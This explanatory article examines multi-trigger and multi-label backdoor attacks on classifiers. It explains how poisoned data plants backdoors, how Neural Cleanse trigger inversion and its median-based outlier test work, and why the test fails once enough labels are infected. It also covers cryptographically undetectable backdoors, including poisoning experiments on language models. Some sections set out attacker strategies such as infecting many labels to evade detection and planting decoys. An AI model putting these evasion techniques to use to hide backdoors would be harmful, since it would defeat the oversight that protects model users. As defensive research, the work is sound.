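# Multi-Trigger and Multi-Label Backdoor Attacks: How Many Infected Labels a Defender Should Assume

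## Backdoors, triggers and infected labels

A backdoor is a rule that a machine-learning model learns in training. It makes the model give an output chosen by an attacker whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and leaves the model's behaviour otherwise normal. The trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a pair of glasses on a face or an unusual phrase in a text. In a classifier, which sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels, the attacker's chosen output is one of those labels. An infected label, or target label, is one to which at least one backdoor sends inputs.

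Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, note that most published work concerns attacks with a single infected label. An attacker can also plant several triggers, infect several labels, or do both. Many detection methods compare a model's labels with one another and look for an outlier, so how well they work depends on how many labels are infected. The defender does not know that number in advance.

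### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Attackers typically plant a backdoor by tampering with the training data. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this backdoor poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Attackers can also use malicious training code or edit a finished model's weights directly.

In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), for example, Wang, Yao and colleagues put a backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier. They used a German benchmark with 43 kinds of sign and 35,288 training images of 32 by 32 pixels. They picked one of the 43 labels at random as the target. They then added a white square of 4 by 4 pixels to the bottom right corner of about a tenth of the training images and changed the labels of those images to the target, whatever sign they showed. Finally, they trained the network in the ordinary way on the altered and unaltered images together.

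In such a training set, the shape and colours of the sign predict the label in the unaltered images, and the white square predicts it in the altered ones. Ordinary training reduces the error on both kinds of image at once, so the network learns both associations. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) explains this by imagining two networks side by side, one that classifies the image and one that only checks for the trigger, joined by a final layer in which the second's output can override the first's. The customer usually fixes the architecture, so the attacker cannot add a second network and has to train a single network to do both jobs. In traffic-sign models they had backdoored, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was in the image.

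Three numbers describe an attack of this kind:

- The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. For the white square it was 97.40%.
- Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. It was 96.51%, against 96.83% for the same network trained on untouched data.
- The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered, here 10%.

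The attack is hard to notice because it lowers clean accuracy by only a third of a percentage point. A customer's held-out test images don't contain the white square, so the backdoored model performs about as well on them as a clean one. Gu and colleagues trained 90 backdoored models to read handwritten digits, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

The attack also works on models other than deep networks. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) covers simpler classifiers, including random forests and linear support vector machines, on two sets of small greyscale images. Attack success rates ranged from 96.7% to 100%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points.

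A poisoning rate of 10% is high for this field. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the most common rates in experiments were 1% and 5%. Attacks can succeed at far lower rates. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added about 50 poisoned samples to about 600,000 training images of faces, a rate of less than 0.01%, and reached an attack success rate above 90%.

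When an attack has several targets, a triggered image counts towards the attack success rate only if the model gives it the label the attacker assigned to its class. Any other wrong answer is a failure, so some evaluations also report the share of triggered inputs that the model still classifies correctly, which *BackdoorBench* (2024), a common test bed for attacks and defences, calls robust accuracy. The two figures need not add up to 100%.

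### Triggers, infected labels and class pairs

Saying that a model "has ten backdoors" is ambiguous because the number could refer to triggers (distinct patterns that activate a backdoor), infected labels or class pairs, and these can vary separately. A class pair is the source class, to which the input really belongs, and the target label the backdoor assigns to it. Order matters because making a model classify stop signs as speed limits is a different attack from the reverse. A model with K classes has K(K−1) class pairs, or 1,806 for the 43 traffic signs.

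The white square is one trigger with one infected label. It covers 42 class pairs because it works on signs from all 42 other classes. The table gives the same counts for the main ways of arranging an attack, where n is the number of triggers in a multi-trigger attack.

| Configuration | Triggers | Infected labels | Class pairs | Class pairs when K = 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger, one label (all-to-one) | 1 | 1 | K−1 | 42 |
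| Several triggers, one label | n | 1 | K−1 | 42 |
| Several triggers, each with its own label | n | n | n(K−1) | 126 for n = 3 |
| One trigger, many labels (all-to-all: class y goes to y+1 modulo K) | 1 | K | K | 43 |

Wang, Yao and colleagues also planted nine triggers for a single label on the same traffic-sign task. Each trigger was a white square in a different position (the corners, the edges and the centre), and each worked more than 90% of the time. A single run of their detector recovered only one of the nine. A defender who counts the infected labels correctly therefore still can't tell from that count how many triggers remain in the model.

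*UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) notes that when each trigger has its own target label, the attack amounts to several all-to-one attacks deployed together. Each trigger causes the model to assign its target label to inputs from every class, so each additional trigger adds one infected label.

In an all-to-all attack, one small trigger infects every label in the model. If the classes are numbered from 0 to K−1, the trigger sends class 0 to label 1, class 1 to label 2 and so on. The last class wraps round to label 0, which is what "modulo K" means. Wang, Tian and colleagues use the term "all-to-X" for an attack that falls between infecting one label and infecting all of them. The attacker sorts the source classes into X groups and gives each group its own target label, with one trigger shared by all the groups.

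An attack's size can differ greatly when measured by class pairs or by infected labels. In the traffic-sign model, an all-to-one attack covers 42 class pairs and infects one label, while an all-to-all attack covers 43 pairs and infects all 43 labels. A single trigger can never cover more than K class pairs in a model with K classes, because the model can map each source class to only one target class for a given trigger. Xiang and colleagues include this condition in their formal definition. An attacker who wanted all 1,806 pairs would therefore need at least 42 triggers, but one is enough to infect all 43 labels.

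The all-to-one and all-to-all attacks both date to 2017, and the literature commonly traces them to *BadNets*. That attribution is exact for the all-to-all attack, which infects every label. Gu and colleagues trained a digit classifier to classify a triggered digit i as i+1. It did so for more than 99% of triggered images, and its average error on clean images was slightly lower than that of the baseline without a backdoor (0.48% against 0.50%).

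Later papers credit the all-to-one attack less precisely. The "single target attack" of Gu and colleagues made a model label one digit as one other digit, and they trained a separate model for each of the 90 possible class pairs. Their best-known demonstration also used one class pair, with the model labelling a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Later authors call this a one-to-one attack, with one trigger, one infected label and one class pair. The face-recognition attack of Chen and colleagues, from the same year, fits the all-to-one description better because it was meant to make the model identify anyone wearing a certain pair of reading glasses as the same target person. Xiang and colleagues credit the all-to-one attack to that paper, and Wang, Tian and colleagues credit it to both.

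Adding target labels can make an attack less successful. Wang, Tian and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, with one trigger and a poisoning rate of only 0.2%. The attack succeeded on 87.8% of triggered images with one target label, on 50.7% with five and on 43.8% with all ten. With several target labels, the model has to learn which group an image belongs to as well as whether the trigger is present, and it learns this poorly from a few poisoned examples.

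### What the defender has to work with

The defender in this literature usually acts after training. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) gives the example of a government agency that buys a trained model and has no right to see its training data. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model for its own product is in a similar position. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed are post-training defences.

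Such a defender has the model, including its weights, and a small set of correctly labelled clean samples from every class. The defender has no training set to search for altered images, no example of a triggered input, and no clean model for comparison. Xiang and colleagues observe that a defender who had a clean model could simply use it instead. They also assume the defender does not know in advance how many class pairs the attacker has used.

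The defender's access to clean samples is the one generous assumption in this setup. Abad and colleagues object that many methods assume clean data from the training set, which someone who downloads a public model will not have. They consider new data of the same kind a fairer assumption. The source of the clean data mattered little for the detector in *Neural Cleanse*. Wang, Yao and colleagues ran it first on training images and then on half of the test images, and it distinguished backdoored models from clean ones in both cases.

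### Trigger inversion

A defender who has no triggered inputs can try to reconstruct the trigger from the model. Trigger inversion does this by using optimisation to search for the smallest change that makes the model assign inputs a given label. NIST calls this trigger reconstruction and credits *Neural Cleanse* with the first such method.

The method describes a candidate trigger by two things. The pattern Δ is an image that holds the trigger's colours. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel and fixes how far the pattern replaces the original at that point. Applying the candidate to a clean image x gives a new image

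x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

so that a pixel with mask value 0 stays as it was and a pixel with mask value 1 takes the pattern's colour completely. Intermediate values blend the two. Real triggers in the early attacks were all-or-nothing, but a continuous mask lets the defender use gradient descent, the same technique that trains networks.

For a suspected target label t, the search then looks for the m and Δ that minimise

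ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

over the clean samples. Here f is the model under inspection and ℓ is the classification loss toward t, which is small when the model assigns x′ to t. The term |m| is the size of the mask, the sum of its values over all pixels, so a solid square of 4 by 4 pixels has size 16. The weight λ sets the balance between the two aims. If λ is too small, the search returns a large patch that works perfectly, and if it is too large, a tiny patch that does not work. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjusted λ as the search ran, so that the final patch sent more than 99% of the clean images to t. They repeated the search for every label in the model and obtained one mask size per label.

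An infected label should need a smaller mask than an uninfected one because the attacker's trigger already sends other classes to it. Suppose a trigger of size 16 sends every class to label t. The search could find that trigger, so the smallest mask for t should be no larger than about 16. An uninfected label has no such trigger, so a patch must outweigh the real features of signs from 42 other classes, which generally requires covering much more of the image.

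The experiments fit this account. On the traffic-sign model, the search returned a mask of size 14.71 for the infected label, in the same corner as the attacker's square. On a face-recognition model with a much larger trigger (size 576), it returned a mask of size 171. The search finds the smallest patch that works, which can be much smaller than the attacker's trigger because the model may have learned to respond to only part of it.

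The reasoning holds only if the trigger works on inputs from every class, because the search is for a single patch that moves them all to the same label. The trigger must also be small compared with the patch needed to move inputs to an uninfected label. When Wang, Yao and colleagues enlarged the square on the traffic signs beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, they could no longer distinguish the infected label's mask by size.

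A small mask does not prove an attack, because some classes have such strong features that they give extreme readings even in clean models, as Yang and colleagues point out. No fixed size therefore separates infected labels from clean ones across all models. *Neural Cleanse* instead flags any label whose mask is unusually small relative to the others in the same model. This test needs most labels to be clean. Its designers assumed they would be, reasoning that an attacker who wants to stay hidden is unlikely to plant many backdoors in one model.

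## The argument that a stealthy attacker plants few backdoors

The assumption that most labels are clean rests on one sentence in the attack model of *Neural Cleanse*, where Wang, Yao and colleagues write that an attacker "is unlikely to risk detection by embedding many backdoors" in one model. In the same passage, they allow for several triggers for one label, so the assumption limits the number of infected labels but not the number of triggers.

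Wang, Yao and colleagues give no evidence about real attackers at this point. Their argument depends on four premises:

- Each added backdoor raises the chance that the defender discovers the attack.
- Each added backdoor costs the attacker something, such as more poisoned data or lower clean accuracy.
- One target label is enough for the attacker's purpose.
- Only one attacker has tampered with the model.

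An attacker who gained little from extra backdoors would have reason to plant only a few, because each one adds risk and effort. But this would limit the total number in a model only if nobody else had planted backdoors in it.

### The chance of discovery

Suppose a defender has a chance p of discovering any one backdoor, and that each discovery is independent of the others. An attack with n backdoors stays hidden only if the defender misses all of them, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the defender finds at least one is therefore

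1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance of discovery per backdoor | 1 backdoor | 10 backdoors | 43 backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 10% | 65% | 99% |
| p = 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 35% |
| p = 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% | 4% |

The strength of the stealth argument depends heavily on p. At p = 0.1 it looks convincing, because going from one backdoor to ten raises the risk from 10% to 65%. An attacker who accepts a total risk of 10% can plant one backdoor at p = 0.1, ten at p = 0.01 and 105 at p = 0.001.

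The formula suits an attacker who is hiding from an audit of the training data. Suppose each backdoor takes up 0.01% of the training set, and an auditor looks at 1,000 randomly chosen examples and recognises any poisoned one. The auditor catches an attack with one backdoor 9.5% of the time and an attack with ten 63% of the time, close to the table's first row. A defender who has only the finished model can't carry out this audit.

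A check of accuracy on clean test images, by contrast, can reveal extra backdoors only if they change how the model classifies images without triggers. Wang, Yao and colleagues gave every label its own trigger in models for handwritten digits, traffic signs and the faces of public figures without hurting classification accuracy, so the extra backdoors hardly raised the risk of these models failing such a check.

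Some defenders inspect inputs while the model is in use. They can see only the triggers that the attacker sends, so unused backdoors don't increase the risk that this inspection will detect the attack. An attacker who plants forty backdoors and uses one faces the same inspection as an attacker who planted only that one.

The formula fails for a test that compares labels with one another, because p then changes with n. In a model with ten labels, trigger inversion might find masks of size 15 for infected labels and about 100 for clean ones. If one label is infected, the median size is about 100 and the small mask stands out. If six are infected, the median is 15 and the small masks no longer stand out.

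Let p(n) be the chance of catching one particular backdoor when the model contains n of them. If p(n) falls in proportion to 1/n, from 0.1 for one backdoor to 0.01 for ten, the total risk stays at about 10%. If it falls faster than that, adding backdoors makes the attack safer. (Independence is also doubtful here, since the test judges all the labels against the same median.)

Wang, Yao and colleagues acknowledge later in their paper that many backdoors make any single trigger "less of an outlier and harder to detect". In their traffic-sign model, detection became very difficult once they had infected more than 8 of the 43 labels. This undercuts the reason they give in the attack model, because a stealthy attacker who knows that the defender will compare labels should infect many of them.

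The premise is more plausible against a detector that scores each label separately. The detector in *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) first makes a repaired copy of the suspect model. For each label, it then searches for a trigger that works on the original but fails on the copy, and it uses the highest score of any label to decide whether the model has a backdoor. A second infected label gives this detector another chance to find a high score without making the first look more normal.

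### What each backdoor costs

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, worked out when a model has enough capacity for any backdoor. They consider problems with two labels, a true classifier h\*, and a family of models from which training picks one. They define the memorisation capacity as the largest k for which there are k separate sets of inputs such that, for each of the 2^k ways to label the sets, some model in the family assigns those labels and still agrees with h\* on ordinary data with probability 1. The sets stand for triggered inputs, which ordinary data does not contain.

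If the capacity is at least k, counting only sets that the attacker's permitted triggers can produce, the attacker can provably carry out k attacks at once, each with a different trigger. If the capacity is zero, no attack of this kind can succeed. The capacity cannot exceed the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of models is.

Three of their examples show how much the capacity can vary:

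- A linear classifier takes inputs with d dimensions, but the ordinary data occupies only s of them. The capacity is at least d − s, because the classifier can respond to the unused dimensions in any way without changing its answers on ordinary data. With 1,000 dimensions and data confined to 200, there is room for at least 800 backdoors.
- The data fills a solid convex region of the space, and the model is again linear. The capacity is zero, since any change to the boundary between the classes would alter some ordinary answers.
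- Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the true label flips s times along the line. If the model can flip up to d times, the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down, because memorising one extra point uses up at most two flips. There can therefore be room for backdoors even when ordinary data covers the whole input space.

The theory also gives a price in poisoned data. For each of k backdoors, the attacker needs a number of examples of the order of

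(VC + log(k/δ)) / ε

where VC is the VC dimension, ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker tolerates failure, and δ is the accepted chance that the whole attack fails. The number of backdoors enters only through its logarithm, so planting many does not make each one much more expensive. The total still grows slightly faster than in proportion to k, and ten backdoors need a little more than ten times the data of one. The requirement doesn't depend on how much clean data there is, so in a very large training set even the total can be a tiny fraction.

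These results assume a learner that picks the model with the fewest errors on its training data. Manoj and Blum point out that arguments from VC dimension do not explain how neural networks generalise, so their formula is a poor guide to exactly what an attacker needs to plant a backdoor in a deep network. The formula also covers only two labels, so it can't show how that requirement changes as an attacker infects more of a large set of labels.

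Wang, Yao and colleagues looked for such a limit by experiment, expecting models to have a "maximum capacity" for backdoors. They saw one in their largest model, a face recogniser with 1,283 labels. Triggers became less reliable, with a noticeable drop in the average attack success rate, but only once they infected more than 15.6% of the labels, or about 200, which is not a small number of backdoors.

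Attackers with little poisoned data reach a limit sooner. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with a poisoning rate of 0.2%, spreading one trigger over all ten labels halved its success rate. Such a drop can restrain an attacker who can alter only a few training examples, but it matters much less to a supplier who trains the whole model.

### Reasons to plant more than one

An intruder who wants a face-recognition system to identify them as a particular employee needs only one target label, but other attackers would gain from having more.

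One benefit of planting several triggers is redundancy. Wang, Yao and colleagues needed three rounds of detection and repair to bring the success rate of their nine traffic-sign triggers below 5%, so a defender who stopped after the first apparent success would have left a working backdoor. This redundancy is still consistent with the clean-majority assumption, because all nine triggers led to one label.

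Keeping the freedom to choose a target label later conflicts with planting few backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could secretly sell applicants a small change to their paperwork that guarantees approval. Those customers all want the same label. If the model recognised faces or traffic signs, each customer might want a different label, and a seller who did not yet know the customers would have a reason to infect every label in advance.

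An attacker could also plant a crude backdoor as a decoy. A defender who finds and removes it may then trust the model and stop looking for a better-hidden one. This works only if the defender repairs infected models instead of rejecting them.

Even if each attacker targets only one label, a model can end up with many infected labels when several attackers act independently. Anyone who can publish text or images on the web can try to poison a dataset collected from it, and may need very little poisoned data to succeed. Lukas and Kerschbaum cite a demonstration on CLIP, OpenAI's model linking images and text, in which 400 poisoned pairs out of 400 million were enough.

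Suppose m attackers each pick one of K labels at random. The expected number of infected labels is

K·(1 − (1 − 1/K)^m)

Seven attackers infect an average of 5.2 out of ten labels, and thirty attackers infect an average of 21.8 out of 43. On average, more than half the labels are infected in both cases, even though each attacker plants few backdoors, as the stealth argument predicts. The assumption of a single attacker fits better when one supplier trains the model on private data.

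### Staying hidden and surviving repair

Attackers who can only alter training data face another constraint, because defenders can repair a model as well as inspect it. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that poisoning more examples makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. They measured detectability as the probability that their detector scores a backdoored model higher than a clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. The figures below are for a small patch trigger.

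| Dataset | Poisoned images | Attack success rate | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 images, 10 labels) | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet (1.23 million images, 1,000 labels) | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

Lukas and Kerschbaum then repaired the CIFAR-10 models by retraining them on a small amount of trusted data. Removing a backdoor planted with 10 images lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing one planted with 2,000 lowered it by nearly two. An attacker who poisons very little escapes detection, but a routine repair removes the backdoor. None of the poisoning attacks they tested was both hard to detect and hard to remove.

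One of those attacks used eight triggers. It kept a success rate of at least 35% after repair, which supports the case for redundancy, but it was also easy to detect. That may be due to the number of poisoned images rather than the number of triggers, since the attack used 1,000 poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and the simple patch attack in the same comparison used 50.

The trade-off partly supports the stealth argument, since a poisoner who wants every backdoor to last must make each one more visible. The trade-off is much weaker for attackers who control the model's parameters. In the same study, an attack that confined the backdoor to a small random subset of the weights kept a success rate of at least 75% after repair and had a detectability of 0.66 or less.

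### Backdoors that are provably hard to detect

The risk of discovery limits the number of backdoors only if each one adds an appreciable risk. At p = 0.0001, an attacker who accepts a total risk of 10% can plant more than a thousand. If concealment were easy and nearly perfect, stealth would give the attacker no reason to plant only a few, and only the model's capacity and the resources needed for poisoning would limit the number.

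Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that such concealment is possible in some settings. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The attacker keeps a secret key and can use it to alter any input slightly so that the model gives any output the attacker wants. One key in effect infects every label, so the attacker does not need to plant a separate backdoor for each target.

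The 2022 result covers any classifier if the defender can only send inputs and read outputs. Even someone who has seen triggered inputs can't produce new ones. However, trigger inversion normally uses the model's weights, and against a defender who has them the proofs cover only two simple kinds of model, one built on random features and the other a random network with a single hidden layer.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the random-features version, an outsider without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the attacker's. Their method covers deep networks, and even a defender with unlimited computing power cannot detect the backdoor by inspecting the weights, apart from a small statistical error. The method requires a fixed random first layer and restrictions on the later ones.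 The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs to which the model gives nearly identical outputs. It does not send inputs to a chosen label, so counting infected labels would not reveal it.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) give the result that applies most closely to the models people download. They planted backdoors in ordinary pre-trained image classifiers, including vision transformers, by changing the weights directly. They proved that telling a backdoored model from a harmless copy with random noise in its weights is at least as hard as Sparse PCA, a statistical problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve in the relevant range. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it describes what happens as the network's layers grow wider and gives no exact error rate for a network of a given size.

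Their experiments covered three architectures and three datasets. They ran three detectors, including *Neural Cleanse*, on the backdoored models and the noisy copies, and scored them by the rate of correct alarms minus the rate of false alarms. The average score was 0.12, where a perfect detector would score 1 and guessing would score 0.

Attack success rates averaged between 61% and 99.6%, depending on the model and dataset. Hiding the backdoor lowered clean accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points in the vision transformers but by as much as 9.1 points in one of the other networks. A buyer who knows how well such models usually perform might notice a loss of nine points. Choudhary and colleagues used a single target class per model, so they did not measure whether ten backdoors would be as well hidden as one.

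Attackers who can only poison data can't get cryptographic protection this strong. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter training only through the labels of poisoned examples. For such a backdoor to work, the model must learn from those examples the rule that decides which inputs count as triggered. A defender with as many labelled examples can learn the same rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant the backdoor.

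Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about sequences of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on a single position, the attacker's model applied it to new sequences with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstruction reached 85–93%. Both accuracies stayed at about 50%, or chance, when the rule combined all 16 positions.

The proof concerns reconstructing a trigger rule from examples, though, and a defender who has only a finished model starts with no triggered inputs. Kaneko also tried to get examples with an existing trigger-inversion method. This worked when the trigger combined up to eight phrases, although it took more examples as the number of phrases rose, and it mostly failed at ten. Poisoners can therefore still make their backdoors hard to find, but attackers who control the weights or the randomness used in training have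 the strongest guarantees of concealment. These attackers include the dishonest training companies and model suppliers that *Neural Cleanse* names in its attack model.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes provably weaken or remove a backdoor without finding it, if the true labels of the task have a suitable mathematical structure. Because the method relies on this structure and does not look for unusual labels, it does not need most labels to be clean.

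## Neural Cleanse: an outlier test that needs mostly clean labels

Trigger inversion gives the defender one mask size for each of the K labels. *Neural Cleanse* then needs a rule for how much smaller than the others a mask must be to count as suspicious.

### From mask sizes to an anomaly index

Let s₁ to s_K be the mask sizes and m their median. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median distance of the sizes from m:

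MAD = median of |sᵢ − m|

The anomaly index of label i is its own distance from m, divided by a multiple of the MAD:

indexᵢ = |sᵢ − m| / (1.4826 · MAD)

In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 (1/0.6745) gives the standard deviation. The index therefore measures distance from the median in standard deviations. Neural Cleanse treats a label as an outlier if its index is above 2, since fewer than 5% of values in a normal distribution lie that far out. It flags the label as infected only if its mask is also smaller than the median, because a large mask means inputs are hard to push towards that label.

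The test flags every label whose mask is smaller than m − 2.97·MAD. If the MAD is more than about a third of the median m, this threshold is negative, and the test cannot flag any label because mask sizes can't be negative.

Wang, Yao and colleagues first tried the test on six models with one infected label each. They had poisoned four of the models themselves. The other two, face-recognition models with 2,622 labels, came from the inventors of a different attack. That attack picks a trigger to excite particular neurons and then retrains part of the model. The index of the most suspicious label was above 3 in all six infected models and below 2 in all the clean versions.

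The test also raised false alarms. In YouTube Face, the face recogniser with 1,283 labels, it flagged 23 clean labels along with the infected one. If mask sizes were normally distributed, about 2.3% of the clean labels, or 29, would fall more than two standard deviations below the median, so 23 is not surprising. But the clean version of the model produced no false alarms, which suggests that mask sizes follow a normal distribution only loosely.

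Inverting a trigger for every label in a model this large took 5.2 hours, or 14.6 seconds per label. Wang, Yao and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping all the searches early and finishing only the 100 most promising ones, plus another 100 chosen at random to estimate the MAD. The infected label's index hardly changed (3.92 against 3.91). A random sample contains, on average, the same share of infected labels as the whole model, so the shortcut still requires most labels to be clean, as the full scan does. It also completes the search for only about 200 labels, so it can't identify more infected labels than that.

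### A worked example with ten labels

Suppose a model has nine clean labels, with mask sizes from 70 to 110 in steps of 5, and one infected label with a mask of size 15. In order, the sizes are 15, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110. The median is 87.5, halfway between the fifth and the sixth. The distances from it range from 2.5 to 72.5, and their median, the MAD, is 12.5. The infected label's index is therefore

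72.5 / (1.4826 × 12.5) = 3.9

which is well above the threshold of 2. The smallest clean label has an index of only 0.9.

Now suppose the attacker infects more labels. Each new infected label also has a mask of size 15 and replaces the remaining clean label with the smallest mask. The last column repeats the calculation with clean mask sizes that are more spread out, from 62 to 118 in steps of 7.

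| Infected labels | Median | MAD | Index of an infected label | Index with clean sizes from 62 to 118 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 15 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 87.5 | 20 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 52.5 | 37.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 15 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

The median doesn't move until the fifth infection, because each infected label takes the place of one that was already below the median. The MAD does grow, because each infected label adds a very large distance, which pushes the middle of the list of distances towards those of the clean labels furthest from the median. If the infected labels had replaced the largest clean ones instead, the median would have fallen too, and the index with four infected labels would have been 1.9, already too low to flag.

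With five infected labels, the median lies halfway between 15 and the smallest clean size, 90. All five infected labels and that clean label are 37.5 from the median. The MAD is also 37.5, so the index is 1/1.4826, or 0.67. The result would be the same for any trigger size below 90, because the distance and the MAD would still be equal.

With six infected labels, the median is itself an infected label's size. More than half the distances from it are zero, so the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero. Real infected masks would vary in size, but the test would still fail. If the six had sizes from 13 to 18, the median would be 17.5 and the MAD 4. The smallest infected mask would have an index of 0.8, and every clean label would have an index above 13. The clean labels would be the outliers, but the test only flags masks smaller than the median, so it would report no backdoor.

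### The breakdown point

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of bad data that can move it arbitrarily far from the right answer. A single extreme value can do this to a mean or a standard deviation. The median and the MAD have a breakdown point of 50%, the highest useful value, because once bad values outnumber good ones, there is no way to tell from the data which are which.

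This robustness is the reason for using the MAD. In the ten-label example, a single infected label is 2.6 standard deviations below the mean. With two infected labels, each is only 1.9 standard deviations below, because together they lower the mean and increase the standard deviation. A test that used the mean and standard deviation with the same threshold would fail at two infected labels, while the MAD test doesn't fail until five.

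The 50% figure is only an upper limit, though. Below it, the median and the MAD can't go arbitrarily wrong, but they can still shift enough to bring the index under 2. How many infected labels this takes depends on the gap between the infected and clean mask sizes, relative to the spread among the clean ones. In the last column of the table, the clean sizes have the same average as before but a wider spread, and the test fails at four infected labels instead of five. If the clean sizes ran from 50 to 130 in steps of 10, a single infected label would have an index of 1.9, and the test would miss it.

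The effect is easier to see for a model with many labels. Suppose the mask sizes of the clean labels follow a normal distribution and the infected labels all have masks of the same size. A lone infected label is flagged only if its mask size is at least 2 standard deviations below the clean average. The required gap grows to about 3.1 standard deviations if 20% of the labels are infected, 4.2 if 30% are, and 6.7 if 40% are. At 50%, no gap is large enough.

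An attacker can also narrow the gap with a larger trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues could still detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image on YouTube Face, but only up to 18% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They attribute the difference to YouTube Face having more labels, since overriding the features of more classes takes a larger patch. They tested trigger size and the number of infected labels separately, but an attacker could combine a moderately large trigger with a moderate number of infected labels.

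If one label in a two-label model is infected, the clean labels are not a majority. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* that the index in a two-label model is always 0.67. The median of two sizes lies halfway between them, so both are equally far from it and the MAD equals that distance. *Neural Cleanse* therefore passes every two-label model, infected or not, which rules it out for tasks such as approving loans or filtering spam. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (2022) explains more generally that a detector looking for anomalies among inverted triggers must first estimate what is normal, and that the number of values available for this estimate depends on the number of classes.

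### Tests with a separate trigger for each label

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested the clean-majority assumption by infecting more and more labels in four models, trained on MNIST, German traffic signs (GTSRB), YouTube Face and PubFig, a set of photographs of 65 public figures. Each infected label had its own trigger with a unique colour pattern.

| Model | Labels | Most infected labels at which detection worked | Share of labels |
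|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 43 | 8 | 18.6% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 375 | 29.2% |
| MNIST | 10 | 3 | 30.0% |
| PubFig | 65 | 24 | 36.9% |

In every model, detection failed well before half the labels were infected, as expected from the effect of spread. If the assumptions of the normal-distribution calculation hold, the GTSRB limit would correspond to infected masks about three standard deviations below the clean average, and the PubFig limit to infected masks nearly six below.

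An attacker could go far past these limits with little loss on MNIST, GTSRB and PubFig, since those models could learn a trigger for every label. On YouTube Face, an attacker would have to infect more than 375 labels to pass the limit, and triggers there became less reliable once more than 15.6% of the labels were infected.

### Patching every label

The comparison between labels failed, but trigger inversion still worked. In GTSRB models with too many infected labels for the outlier test, it recovered the correct trigger for every infected label, and all of these triggers had smaller masks than any clean label. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender could inspect the recovered triggers by eye. A compact white square in the same corner for many labels would be suspicious even if none of them was an outlier.

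A defender can also repair every label without deciding which ones are infected. Neural Cleanse's repair method, called unlearning, takes a tenth of the original training images and adds the recovered trigger to a fifth of those without changing their correct labels. The defender then trains the model on this set for one pass, which teaches it to ignore the trigger.

This lowered the attack success rate to below 7% in all six models with one infected label. On GTSRB, the rate fell from 97.40% to 0.14%, and clean accuracy dropped by 3.6 percentage points, the largest loss among the six. Training on clean images alone left the attack success rate above 93% in the four models that Wang, Yao and colleagues had poisoned, so the recovered trigger was essential there. In the two models made with the other attack, clean images alone lowered the rate to 10.91% and 0%.

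Neural Cleanse also tests pruning, which disables the neurons that respond most strongly to the recovered trigger. Pruning 30% of the neurons in one layer of the GTSRB model reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero but lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. In one of the two models that others had poisoned, the recovered trigger mostly stopped working after pruning, but the attacker's original trigger still succeeded 87.3% of the time. Unlearning reduced the original trigger's success rate to 3.70%.

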